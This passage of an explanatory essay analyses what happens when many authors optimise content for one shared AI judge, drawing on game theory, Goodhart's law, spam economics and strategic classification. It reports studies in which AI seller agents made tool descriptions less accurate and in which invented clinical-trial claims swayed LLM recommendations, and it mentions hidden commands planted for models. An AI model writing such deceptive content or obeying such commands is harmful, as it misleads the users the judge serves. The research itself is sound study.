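# What happens to content when many authors optimize for the same AI judge

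## What it means for many authors to write for one AI judge

An AI judge is a language model whose scores, rankings, citations or selections determine which submitted content earns a reward, such as a sale, a reader's visit or a job interview. Search services, online shops and employers use such models, and the people who supply the content have started to write for them. Many suppliers usually face the same model, so what each one does for its own benefit changes how useful the model's choices are to everyone else. Economists and computer scientists have begun to measure this effect.

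Suppose ten sellers list the same kind of camera, and a shopper's AI assistant reads the listings and recommends two. The cameras are about equally good, so each seller has a one-in-five chance of being recommended. One seller discovers that a sentence about independent laboratory tests nearly always gets a listing recommended. The sentence takes ten minutes to write, and any rival can copy it. A month later all ten listings include it, and each seller's chance is back to one in five. The shopper can no longer tell which sellers, if any, really had their cameras tested.

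The assistant here is the judge, and the sellers are authors, meaning anyone who supplies content to the judge. The company that runs the assistant and sets its rules is the provider. The shopper is the user, whom the judge is supposed to serve. The shopper wants neutral advice, the provider wants good answers, and the sellers want sales.

### Two things that can go wrong separately

A commons is a resource that many can use and none controls, like a shared pasture. The commons around an AI judge has two parts. One is the reliability of the verdicts, or how well the assistant's picks match the cameras that would serve the shopper best. The other is the quality of the content pool, or how accurate and useful the listings are to anyone who reads them. The provider owns the model but does not write the listings, so it cannot secure either part by itself.

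*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad content does not always lead to bad verdicts. The researchers built markets in which ten real software tools for collecting Amazon or Instagram data competed for AI buyers. AI agents wrote the tools' descriptions, following a one-sentence instruction to get selected more often, and the buyers saw only those descriptions. The tools never changed, and the researchers had run every tool on every target beforehand, so they knew which choices were right.

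With four of the five seller models, the descriptions became less accurate. On Amazon, the average description started with 0.4 claims that the tool mostly failed to deliver and ended with between 0.9 and 1.6. Buyers still chose about as well as before, and in eleven of the sixteen markets they finished better off, partly because longer lists of what a tool returns also helped them identify the capable tools. With the fifth model, both parts of the commons were lost. The sellers copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and the buyers mostly took whichever tool was listed first. Their success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have achieved by picking at random.

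In hiring, the opposite happened, and the text improved but became a weaker signal. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term online work, gave some of its members a tool that drafts cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that letters came to fit the job posts more closely, while the correlation between a letter's fit and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The employers were people, not models, and the study measured fit by keyword overlap, which is a crude measure of quality. But whoever reads the letters, fit is poor evidence about the applicant once anyone can produce a well-fitted letter. The employers turned to work histories instead, and the study found no change in overall hiring, which suggests that a judge with other evidence can lose one signal without much visible damage.

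### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Whether rewriting harms the commons depends on whether it is improvement or gaming. Both raise the score, but only improvement makes the content more useful to the people the judge serves. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) states a version of this distinction in causal terms, where an author's response to a scoring rule is improvement if it has a good effect on the real outcome that the score is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

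A camera seller can improve a listing by adding the true battery life, or game the judge by making up a number. The two listings can be word for word the same, so a judge that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three commercial models skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and the others from invented brands. Without further information, the models picked an invented brand over the famous one about 4% of the time. When the invented brand's description cited authority, including clinical trials that never took place, the figure rose to 73%. With warnings about limited stock, it was only about 12%. The models gave weight to evidence and little to sales pressure, which is sensible but leaves them open to fake trials.

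Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it without effort or penalty and the listener cannot check it. Tang and colleagues apply the standard result about cheap talk to product descriptions. Every seller wants to be chosen, whatever its product can do, so every seller will make any claim that helps, and the claim then carries no information.

Text can also lose its value without anyone lying. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also studied Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring an application took effort and abler workers found it easier, so tailoring was evidence of ability. In their model of that market, employers without this evidence hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

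Generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of editing content so that AI search services cite or recommend it more often, includes both gaming and improvement. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, proposes four tests for telling them apart:

- The facts and qualifications survive the rewrite.
- A reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The text informs the user and does not issue hidden commands to the model.
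- The author discloses the commercial interest and does not fabricate criticism of rivals.

A judge might find hidden commands in the text itself, but most of the other tests require the earlier version of the page or information from outside it.

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a score under this kind of pressure. Its familiar wording, from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts how central banks had adopted certain monetary statistics as targets, which in most cases then lost their relation to inflation.

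The camera case works the same way. While only makers who had run laboratory tests mentioned them, the mention was a decent sign of a good camera, and the assistant's preference for it was reasonable. But the preference gave every maker a reason to mention tests, so the mention stopped being a reliable sign and the preference was no longer justified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the end state for AI benchmarks, where the score increasingly measures the optimization itself. With listings, the assistant's preference would increasingly reflect skill at writing for the assistant.

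El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Roughly, the largest possible exaggeration matters more than the typical seller's, because the largest may get the top score.

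### What changes when everyone faces the same judge

A single seller can game a single judge, but when many buyers share that judge, the seller can reuse the same trick on all of them. If ten shops each employed a human buyer, a phrase that persuaded one might fail with the next, and the seller would have to start again at each shop. A single model used in millions of conversations tends to favor the same phrase in all of them.

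Authors may not need to find the phrase themselves. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) had AI agents rewrite documents to climb a ranking that another AI produced. The agents did better when they ran on the same model as the ranker. Access to the judge's model is therefore an advantage, and anyone can buy it if the model is commercial. Authors who still lose can copy the winners. The paper cites earlier ranking contests, among people and among AI agents, in which losers did this and the documents became more alike.

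A trick that works for many authors is also worth selling. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes firms such as Profound and AirOps that repeatedly query AI search services, record which pages the services cite, and produce content to match. Such a firm studies the judge once and spreads the cost over all its clients, who may well be competitors.

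Portability also has benefits. If the judge rewards accurate specifications, every seller learns that too, and when the provider corrects a weakness, the trick that exploited it stops working everywhere at once.

Separate judges have another advantage, which nobody has to design: they make separate mistakes. If one reviewer undervalues a good camera, another may overvalue it, and across many reviewers the errors tend to cancel. With a shared judge they do not. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a simple formula for the loss. For N judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

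N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In one experiment, ten copies of a small open model answered factual questions with a correlation of about 0.70, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges levels off at 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.43 here. Pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten models with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

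Buying models from different companies may therefore bring less variety than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms ranks the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random.

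Some of that overlap is justified, since accurate judges should agree that a weak applicant is weak. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree, and that two judges can fail on the same hard questions without any connection between them. The exact size of the problem is therefore open to argument, though its direction is less so. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. Judges with common weaknesses are also easier for authors to game, which is why some proposed defences combine several different judges.

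### Why nobody stops

The ten camera sellers would gain nothing from their month of copying, and any of them could have foreseen it. Put some numbers on the case. A recommendation is worth $100 a day, keeping the listing tuned to the assistant costs $5 a day, and a listing with the trick always beats a listing without it. One seller's expected daily earnings are then:

| | The other nine leave their listings alone | The other nine use the trick |
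|---|---|---|
| **This seller leaves its listing alone** | $20 | $0 |
| **This seller uses the trick** | $95 | $15 |

Each seller does better by using the trick, whatever the others do: they end up with $95 instead of $20 if the others stay honest, and $15 instead of $0 if the others use it too. All ten therefore use it and end up with $15 each, although they could have had $20 each by leaving the listings alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when all defect. The outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that no author gains by changing their own content while the others keep theirs. A seller who goes back to the honest listing drops from $15 to nothing.

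Chu and Hou tested something close to this with ten products and one recommendation. On their payoff scale, the first unknown brand to cite authority gained 0.802. When all nine unknown brands did it, each gained 0.007, and the models went back to recommending the famous brand 94% of the time. Unknown brands that abstained while others took part received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Each brand therefore had a clear incentive to join in, but it is less clear that the unknown brands lost collectively, because they had started from zero and ended roughly where they began. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, had earlier measured a dilemma in which the participants did lose, using camera listings on live AI search services.

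The sellers' loss in the table comes entirely from the $5 cost of rewriting. Language models are making rewriting nearly free, and if it cost nothing, the ten sellers would end where they started, with $20 each. The shopper would still face ten listings that each contain a worthless sentence. The table omits this loss because it is an externality, an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the AI sellers that wrecked their market had only followed their instructions, and the harm fell on the buyers.

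Rival authors also lose, but in a different way from users. Martinez notes that in the experiment that gave GEO its name, adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115% and lowered that of the first-ranked source by 30%. This transfers visibility from one author to another, which may even be fair. When verdicts become less reliable, however, users lose something that no author gains.

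### Where this arises

AI search engines such as Perplexity write their own answers and usually cite sources, and publishers compete for the citations. Shopping assistants pick a few products out of many; *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's product recommendations as examples. In peer review, researchers who suspect that models influence the reviews have a reason to write for the models, as Nachimovsky and colleagues remark with their own paper in mind. In hiring, employers can screen résumés with the same few models, while applicants use models to write their applications.

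Much of the early research on these settings tested changes to one page while its competitors stayed the same. Martinez argues that such tests cannot predict an equilibrium, since one author's rewrite changes the results of all the others. The evidence that matters comes from cases where many authors optimize. The three questions are whether the content gets better or worse, whether the judge still favors what serves users, and what countermeasures achieve, including how they affect honest authors.

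## Economic models: the overused commons, spam and wasteful contests

The camera sellers' dilemma resembles three problems that economists studied long before language models existed. Too many boats work one fishing ground, bulk mailers fill inboxes with messages that almost nobody wants, and lobbyists spend heavily on a favor that only one of them can win. The economic model for each problem leads to a different prediction about authors who write for one judge.

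### Fishing grounds and pastures

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. So each herdsman has a reason to keep adding cows even after the pasture has more than it can feed.

The strength of that reason depends on how many people share the damage. Suppose that falsely claiming a laboratory test earns a camera seller an extra $30 but costs the sellers as a group $100, because some shoppers stop trusting the assistant. A seller with no competitors would lose the whole $100, so it would not make the claim. One of ten sellers would lose only $10 and gain $20 overall. If all ten do it, each gains $30 and loses $100. With these numbers, the lie starts to pay once four sellers share the damage, and a large marketplace has thousands. The calculation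 leaves out the shoppers' losses.

The economist H. Scott Gordon had worked out the theory for fisheries fourteen years before Hardin. He had surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the number of lobster fishermen and traps had grown substantially while the catch had not risen in years. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributes such problems to the sea yielding no economic rent, which is income beyond what it takes to attract people and equipment to the work. Newcomers decide whether to fish by looking at what the average boat catches. But each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, so it adds less to the total catch than it brings home. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, which leaves no rent.

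Suppose, for example, that when n boats are fishing, each catches fish worth $(100 − n) a day, and that running a boat costs $20 a day, including what its crew could earn elsewhere.

| | Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One owner maximizes profit** | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| **One owner maximizes the catch** | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| **Open access, a boat costs $20** | 80 | $20 | $1,600 | $0 |
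| **Open access, a boat costs $10** | 90 | $10 | $900 | $0 |

The last row matters most for AI writing. When boats get cheaper, more of them fish, the total catch falls, and the fishermen still earn no rent.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies this reasoning to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords and money. The resource is the pool of money that phishers can steal. Each stolen dollar may shrink the pool by more than a dollar, because victims become more careful with their other accounts. When automation makes phishing cheaper, the first phishers to automate profit briefly. Then all phishers increase their effort until the profit disappears, and together they steal less than before. Herley and Florêncio conclude that a growing volume of phishing is a sign of failure, much as trawlers going farther out is a sign that the nearby grounds are empty.

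In the commons model, the shared resource is the weight that an AI judge and its users give to authors' claims. A shopper who buys a bad camera because of a made-up product test will probably trust the next test less, even if it is real. The model then predicts that cheap AI writing will lead to much more gaming of the judge without making it more profitable for those who do it.

That prediction holds only if authors already overuse the resource. In the example above, open access would attract 40 boats if each cost $60, and a fall in the cost to $50 would raise the total catch from $2,400 to $2,500. Similarly, while a trick is new and few authors know it, making writing easier could increase what they earn from it as a group. The evidence from phishing does not establish how often overuse occurs. Herley and Florêncio argue that popular estimates of phishing losses were up to fifty times too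 high, and they cite a PayPal executive who said in 2007 that phishing was not among the company's five largest loss threats. This suggests that phishers earned less than people thought, but it does not show that their takings fell as their effort rose, which remains a deduction from the model.

Authors may also keep gaming the judge after it no longer benefits them. Herley and Florêncio list three reasons people keep working an exhausted resource at a loss: emotional ties to the work, hope of a lucky break, and poor information. Poor information seems the most likely reason with AI judges. Firms that sell optimization have an incentive to publicize the clients whose visibility rose, so an author who reads those stories learns little about how the average client fared.

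Authors differ from fishing boats in one important way, which is that they can improve the shared resource as well as deplete it. An author who adds the true battery life to a product listing, for example, improves the content pool by giving the judge more information. A limit on all rewriting would stop such improvements along with the gaming.

The judge also has an owner, its provider. Karpoff (2021) criticizes Hardin for tracing the problem to free choice in a world of limited capacity, and argues that Gordon and other writers on property rights explained it better. In their account, the problem arises because nobody can keep boats out. A single owner of the fishing ground in the example would stop at 40 boats, and a provider can similarly turn authors away, charge them or limit what they submit. But the provider would set the limits that suit itself. It loses money when shoppers notice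 bad recommendations and leave, but may lose nothing otherwise.

The word "commons" is an imperfect fit for an AI judge. McKean sorts goods by how hard it is to exclude people from them and by whether one person's use leaves less for the next. Pastures and fisheries are hard to keep people out of and easy to deplete, but a thousand shoppers can read the same recommendation from a judge without using it up. Only the authors who game the judge deplete it. A provider can exclude them if it can identify them, but identifying them is difficult.

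### Commons that the users govern

Many real commons have lasted for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work on why. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that people in experiments overharvest less and earn more together if they can talk to each other, although game theory predicts that talk without commitment will change nothing. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also count against the presumption that governments always look after such resources better than their users do.

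Ostrom calls this communication "cheap talk", the term economists also use for the sellers' uncheckable claims. Such talk is worthless to a shopper, but it can help herdsmen a great deal when they all want the pasture to survive.

Talk alone is seldom enough outside the laboratory. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* sets out what lasting arrangements have in common:

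- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- What users may take is in proportion to the labor, materials or money they put in.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors check both the resource and the behavior of its users.

Ostrom also stresses graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start small and grow with each repeated offense.

A scientific conference that uses an AI judge meets several of these conditions. Its authors submit under their own names, many of them also review, and the community can change the rules. An online marketplace knows its sellers and can warn them before suspending them, but it usually writes the rules alone. AI search on the open web meets almost none of the conditions. Nobody can list the members, and a publisher that loses its standing can return under another web address, so penalties meant to grow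 with each offense stay at the first level.

Monitoring is difficult in all three settings. A herdsman can count a neighbor's cows, but a provider can't see whether a laboratory test took place. Rival camera makers may be better able to spot a false claim, because they know the products and lose sales to it. This supports giving authors some part in the monitoring, though rivals also have a motive to accuse honest competitors.

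Self-government among sellers would also have to serve shoppers. Villagers who preserve a pasture do so mostly for their own use, but sellers' listings are meant for shoppers. Sellers might agree to describe their products honestly, or they might agree on rules that benefit only themselves.

### The arithmetic of spam

Unlike fishermen, who suffer when the sea is empty, spammers bear none of the losses they cause others. Spamming is viable because sending a message costs so little. A mailing is profitable as long as the share of recipients who buy, multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of one more message.

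*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares email spam with paper mail. A million letters might cost $250,000 and bring 21,500 responses, or about $12 per response, so the sender has to care who receives them. Each email costs very little to send, so a campaign can make money even if very few people respond, and the sender is likely to earn most by sending as many as possible.

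To measure how few people respond to spam, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent it. They changed the links in some messages to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. The copy recorded what visitors put in their shopping carts and showed an error page when they tried to check out. Over 26 days, the altered campaign targeted 347,590,389 addresses. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of the messages. The site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy products worth a total of $2,731.88.

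That is one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages, and revenue of about $7.90 per million. A spammer working on commission would keep perhaps half of that, or $4. Sending a million messages cost a little under $80 at retail, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost heavily. Storm kept sending anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price. The researchers counted every attempted purchase as a sale, and they warn strongly against applying their response rate to other campaigns. But profit in other campaigns also depends heavily on the cost of sending. Even at Storm's response rate, a campaign that would lose money at $80 per million messages would make a reasonable profit at $1.

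Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Others therefore lost about $100 for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs in other countries. An earlier version of the paper (Reiley and Rao, 2012) instead gives the ratio per dollar of profit, which is lower than revenue because much of the revenue goes on expenses, and puts it at about three times that of car theft.

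Cheap AI writing can make text worth producing even when it is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a tailored pitch takes a writer an hour, at $40, and a success is worth $200. The pitch is worth writing only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of success. If a model writes it for two cents, one success in 10,000 covers the cost. It then makes financial sense to apply for almost any job, however poor the match, and to publish a page for almost any search query, however obscure. If a person needs one minute to read and reject each pitch, 10,000 pitches take up about 167 hours of other people's time for one $200 success.

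An AI judge reduces the burden of reading the 10,000 pitches, because a model can do it for very little money. It also removes a limit on volume, since human readers would have given up long before the end. The remaining loss comes from bad pitches that the judge accepts. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand, ten reach the user, who may not know that the other 9,990 existed.

Spammers used to have to choose between writing a few good messages and sending many bad ones. Language models weaken that trade-off, which makes spam harder to recognize by the sender's obvious ignorance of the recipient.

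Authors who face a judge differ from spammers in other ways. A spammer looks for the one person in millions who will respond, whereas a trick that works on a shared judge may work nearly every time until rivals copy it. For a seller with one camera to list, finding the trick matters far more than volume. The spam model fits better where one author can submit many times, as with web pages, job applications and papers. A filter can also discard all spam, because inboxes work well without it, but a judge can't discard every submission and has to find the good ones among texts that look much the same.

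The spam calculation also treats a sender's chance of success as fixed. But when an assistant recommends two cameras out of ten, each seller's chance depends on what the other nine do.

### Contests in which everyone spends more

The economist Gordon Tullock modeled this kind of rivalry with lobbyists in mind. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A seller who spends x while the others together spend S can therefore expect to earn

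Vx / (x + S) − x.

An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. The seller stops where the two are equal, at VS / (x + S)² = 1. If all n rivals are alike they all spend the same, so S equals (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = (n − 1)V / n².

The total spending is then (n − 1)V / n, and each rival keeps V / n² on average. For a prize of $100:

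| Rivals | Each one's chance | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | 20% | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | 10% | $9 | $90 | $1 |
| 100 | 1% | $0.99 | $99 | $0.01 |

Ten sellers who each spend $9 competing for a $100 prize spend $90 in total, yet each has the same one-in-ten chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything. Each makes $1 on average, and none can do better by changing only its own spending. A seller who cut its spending to $4 would make 71 cents on average, and one who raised it to $20 would lose 20 cents.

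An agreement to spend less would be hard to sustain. If all ten sellers agreed to spend $1 each, each would keep $9 on average. A seller who broke the agreement and spent $21 would win 70% of the time and keep $49 on average.

In Tullock's contest, the waste does not shrink as rewriting gets cheaper, because sellers can always do more of it. Suppose the price of a rewrite falls from $1 to one cent for everybody. Only a seller's share of the total effort matters, so each still spends $9, which now buys 900 rewrites instead of nine. The waste stays at $90, and the volume of rewriting grows a hundredfold. In the earlier example of the ten sellers, each either used the one known trick or did not, so they lost nothing if the trick was free. Which example is closer to reality depends on whether there is always something more to try. Authors will soon have nothing left to buy if the judge responds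 to a few fixed features, but they have a reason to keep spending if it responds to small changes in wording or to the number of pages that mention a product.

The formula is not a reliable forecast of actual budgets. People in laboratory contests often spend more than it predicts, while estimates from real lobbying tend to be much lower, which economists call the Tullock paradox. *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) offers an explanation for the low estimates, which is that winners may have to share the prize and their number may depend on the contest itself. In that model, however, sharing also raises total effort and waste. An assistant that recommends several cameras instead of one would therefore not necessarily reduce the effort sellers put into competing.

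Two other assumptions in Tullock's model fit AI judges badly. The first is that rivals are equals. In the skincare experiment described earlier, AI models almost always preferred a famous brand until its unknown competitors cited authority. A seller with a large head start, or almost no chance of winning, has less reason to spend. The second is that the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending. If one sentence nearly always decides the recommendation, a small lead is worth much more, and rivals will spend more to get it.

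### Waste and worse content

The contest model predicts how much sellers spend, but not what shoppers get for it. Ten sellers could spend their $90 on adjectives that neither help nor mislead anyone, which would waste the money without making the listings worse. They could also spend it on real laboratory tests. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, includes a similar case, in which people share an output that their own labor produces, so the more they work to increase their shares, the more there is to divide.

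Whether a contest is merely wasteful or also harms shoppers depends on what they gain from the sellers' spending. Let b be the value to shoppers of each dollar spent. If ten sellers spend a total of $90 competing for a $100 prize, the overall loss is 90 × (1 − b) dollars. If b is zero, the full $90 is wasted. If b is one, shoppers gain as much as the sellers spend, so there is no loss. If b is 1.5, society is $45 better off. Gaming can make b negative. At −0.5, shoppers lose $45 on top of the $90 the sellers waste, for a total loss of $135.

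Tullock's model does not determine b, which depends on what the judge rewards and on how much gaming makes good and bad listings harder to tell apart. Two judges could therefore lead to the same spending even if one improves the content and the other ruins it.

Sellers' spending can also fall because shoppers have lost faith in the assistant. If half of the shoppers stop using it, a recommendation is worth $50 instead of $100, and the ten sellers cut their total spending from $90 to $45. A provider that tracked only the sellers' effort could mistake this drop for an improvement.

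## Theory of content quality when authors adapt to a scoring rule

Tullock's contest model does not specify what users get for the money that authors spend. Other models predict how authors respond to a given scoring rule. Their conclusions differ on whether strong rewards improve content, mostly because they make different assumptions about what authors can do to raise a score.

### Allowing for gaming in advance

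Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and may change the application, at a cost that both players know. Contestant makes the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, as long as it costs less than acceptance is worth. Jury wants to accept the applicants who deserved it before they changed anything.

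Jury can sometimes achieve this by anticipating the gaming. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, a place is worth $400 to a family, and a book costs $10. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in, but not 40. If the school demands 90 books, a family with 51 will buy the 39 it lacks, while a family with 50 would need 40 and won't buy them, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

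This rule is accurate but wasteful. The family with 51 books spends $390 on books it will never read to keep the place it already deserved, and Jury's goal doesn't count that spending. Similarly, if an AI judge discounted every seller's claims by the same amount, honest sellers would have to boast enough to offset the discount or lose to sellers who did.

Hardt and colleagues give Jury a fast method for getting arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs work roughly as they do with books, where each state has a price and an applicant pays the difference in price to move from one to another. In tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard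 assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning roughly that no small adjustment would improve them.

The school's solution depends on every family paying the same price for books and on the extra books never helping a child. But authors facing an AI judge differ in how easily they can game it, and some of their changes are real improvements.

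### When real work pays best

A scoring rule can also encourage people to do something useful. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when this is possible. In its main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. In a simple version, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

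If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5. With these numbers, studying raises the grade most as long as the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of it. The teacher doesn't have to catch anyone cheating, because studying raises both scores, while cheating raises only the test score and copying only the homework score.

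This stops working if gaming is too productive. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over, so no weighting of the test and the homework makes studying worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some scoring rule can induce an activity unless people can replace that activity with others that take less time in total and produce scores at least as high on every measure. They also prove that if some rule that always rewards better scores can induce the activity, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

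Their model has one student and no competitors, but the reasoning also applies to a ranking if each author has a fixed amount of time. A higher score never lowers an author's rank, whatever the others do, so each author will use the time in whatever way raises the score most.

Language models make the favorable case less likely. Without a model, a camera seller might have to invent specifications, imitate expert prose and fabricate customer reviews separately. A model can do all three in one rewrite. In the classroom example, this would be like a form of cheating that raises both test and homework scores by 3 points an hour, when studying raises each by 2. A judge that sees only text could still have this problem even if it checked a hundred features of a listing, because one rewrite might improve all of them.

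However, a scoring rule can reward real work if it includes even one measure that only real work can improve and gives that measure enough weight. For a camera, the measure might be how many buyers return it, if sellers cannot falsify the figure.

To choose the weights, the evaluator also has to know how much each activity, including each form of gaming, raises each score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to cases where the people being evaluated do not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect what it measures.

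### When some authors game better than others

The school could correct for gaming because it knew how many books each family would buy. It could not do so if some families had an uncle with a secondhand bookshop. A home with 90 books might then belong to keen readers or to the bookseller's relatives, and the school could not tell which from the count alone.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in what they would do without a reward and in how easily they can do more to earn one. As the reward grows, their actions reveal more about the second trait, gaming ability, and less about the first, which is usually what an observer wants to know. Economists call this effect muddled information.

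A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an AI judge gives each listing a score of

score = quality + stakes × gaming ability.

"Stakes" means how much an author gains from a higher score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) applies a similar formula to web search, where gaming ability represents a site owner's skill at, or interest in, search engine optimization.

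In an example with two sellers, quality and gaming ability are measured relative to the average. Anna's camera has a quality of 1, and her gaming ability is 0. Ben's camera has a quality of 0, and his gaming ability is 0.5. At stakes of 1, Anna outscores Ben 1 to 0.5. At stakes of 2 they tie, and at stakes of 4 Ben outscores Anna 2 to 1, although neither camera has changed.

Suppose that across a whole market, quality has a variance of 1, gaming ability has a variance of 0.25, and the two are unrelated. The variance of the scores is then 1 + 0.25 × stakes², so quality explains 80% of the variation in scores at stakes of 1, 50% at stakes of 2 and 20% at stakes of 4. If both traits follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen listings gets the higher score about 85%, 75% and 65% of the time at those three levels of stakes.

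The result also depends on who is good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, whereas students with the resources to train for a test may also be better prepared in general. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that quality explains in each case:

| Stakes | Gaming ability unrelated to quality | Better authors tend to game better (correlation 0.5) | Worse authors tend to game better (correlation −0.5) |
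|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| **2** | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| **4** | 20% | 57% | 0% |

In the last column, scores carry no information about quality when the stakes are 4, and above 4 a high score is a sign of a bad product.

None of this happens if all authors game the judge equally well, because every score rises by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, and only the effort is wasted. A writing tool that gave everyone the same gaming ability could therefore make a judge's rankings more reliable, even if it led to more gaming. This assumes that every author's score can still rise. In the earlier camera example, the sellers who had really run laboratory tests already mentioned them, so their scores didn't rise when their rivals copied the sentence.

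The formula also implies that an assistant's recommendations become less reliable for everyone as more shoppers use it, because the recommendations are then worth more to sellers. Frankel and Kartik describe an externality of this kind in their original paper, in which showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. A provider can limit this loss of reliability by giving less weight to whatever authors can manipulate, but it then also makes less use of the real information in it.

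### Higher quality without happier users

In the muddled-information example, an author's quality is fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) lets authors choose both how good their content is and how much to game the platform's recommendations. It models platforms that recommend whatever attracts the most engagement, such as clicks, shares or viewing time. Users like quality and dislike gaming tricks, but both attract engagement.

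In one version of their model, engagement equals quality plus gaming. A user's benefit is

quality − gaming + 1,

where the 1 is the benefit of plain content that took no effort to make. The platform recommends the most engaging item whose benefit is not negative, since users would refuse anything worse. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, a unit of quality costs 1, and a unit of gaming costs less.

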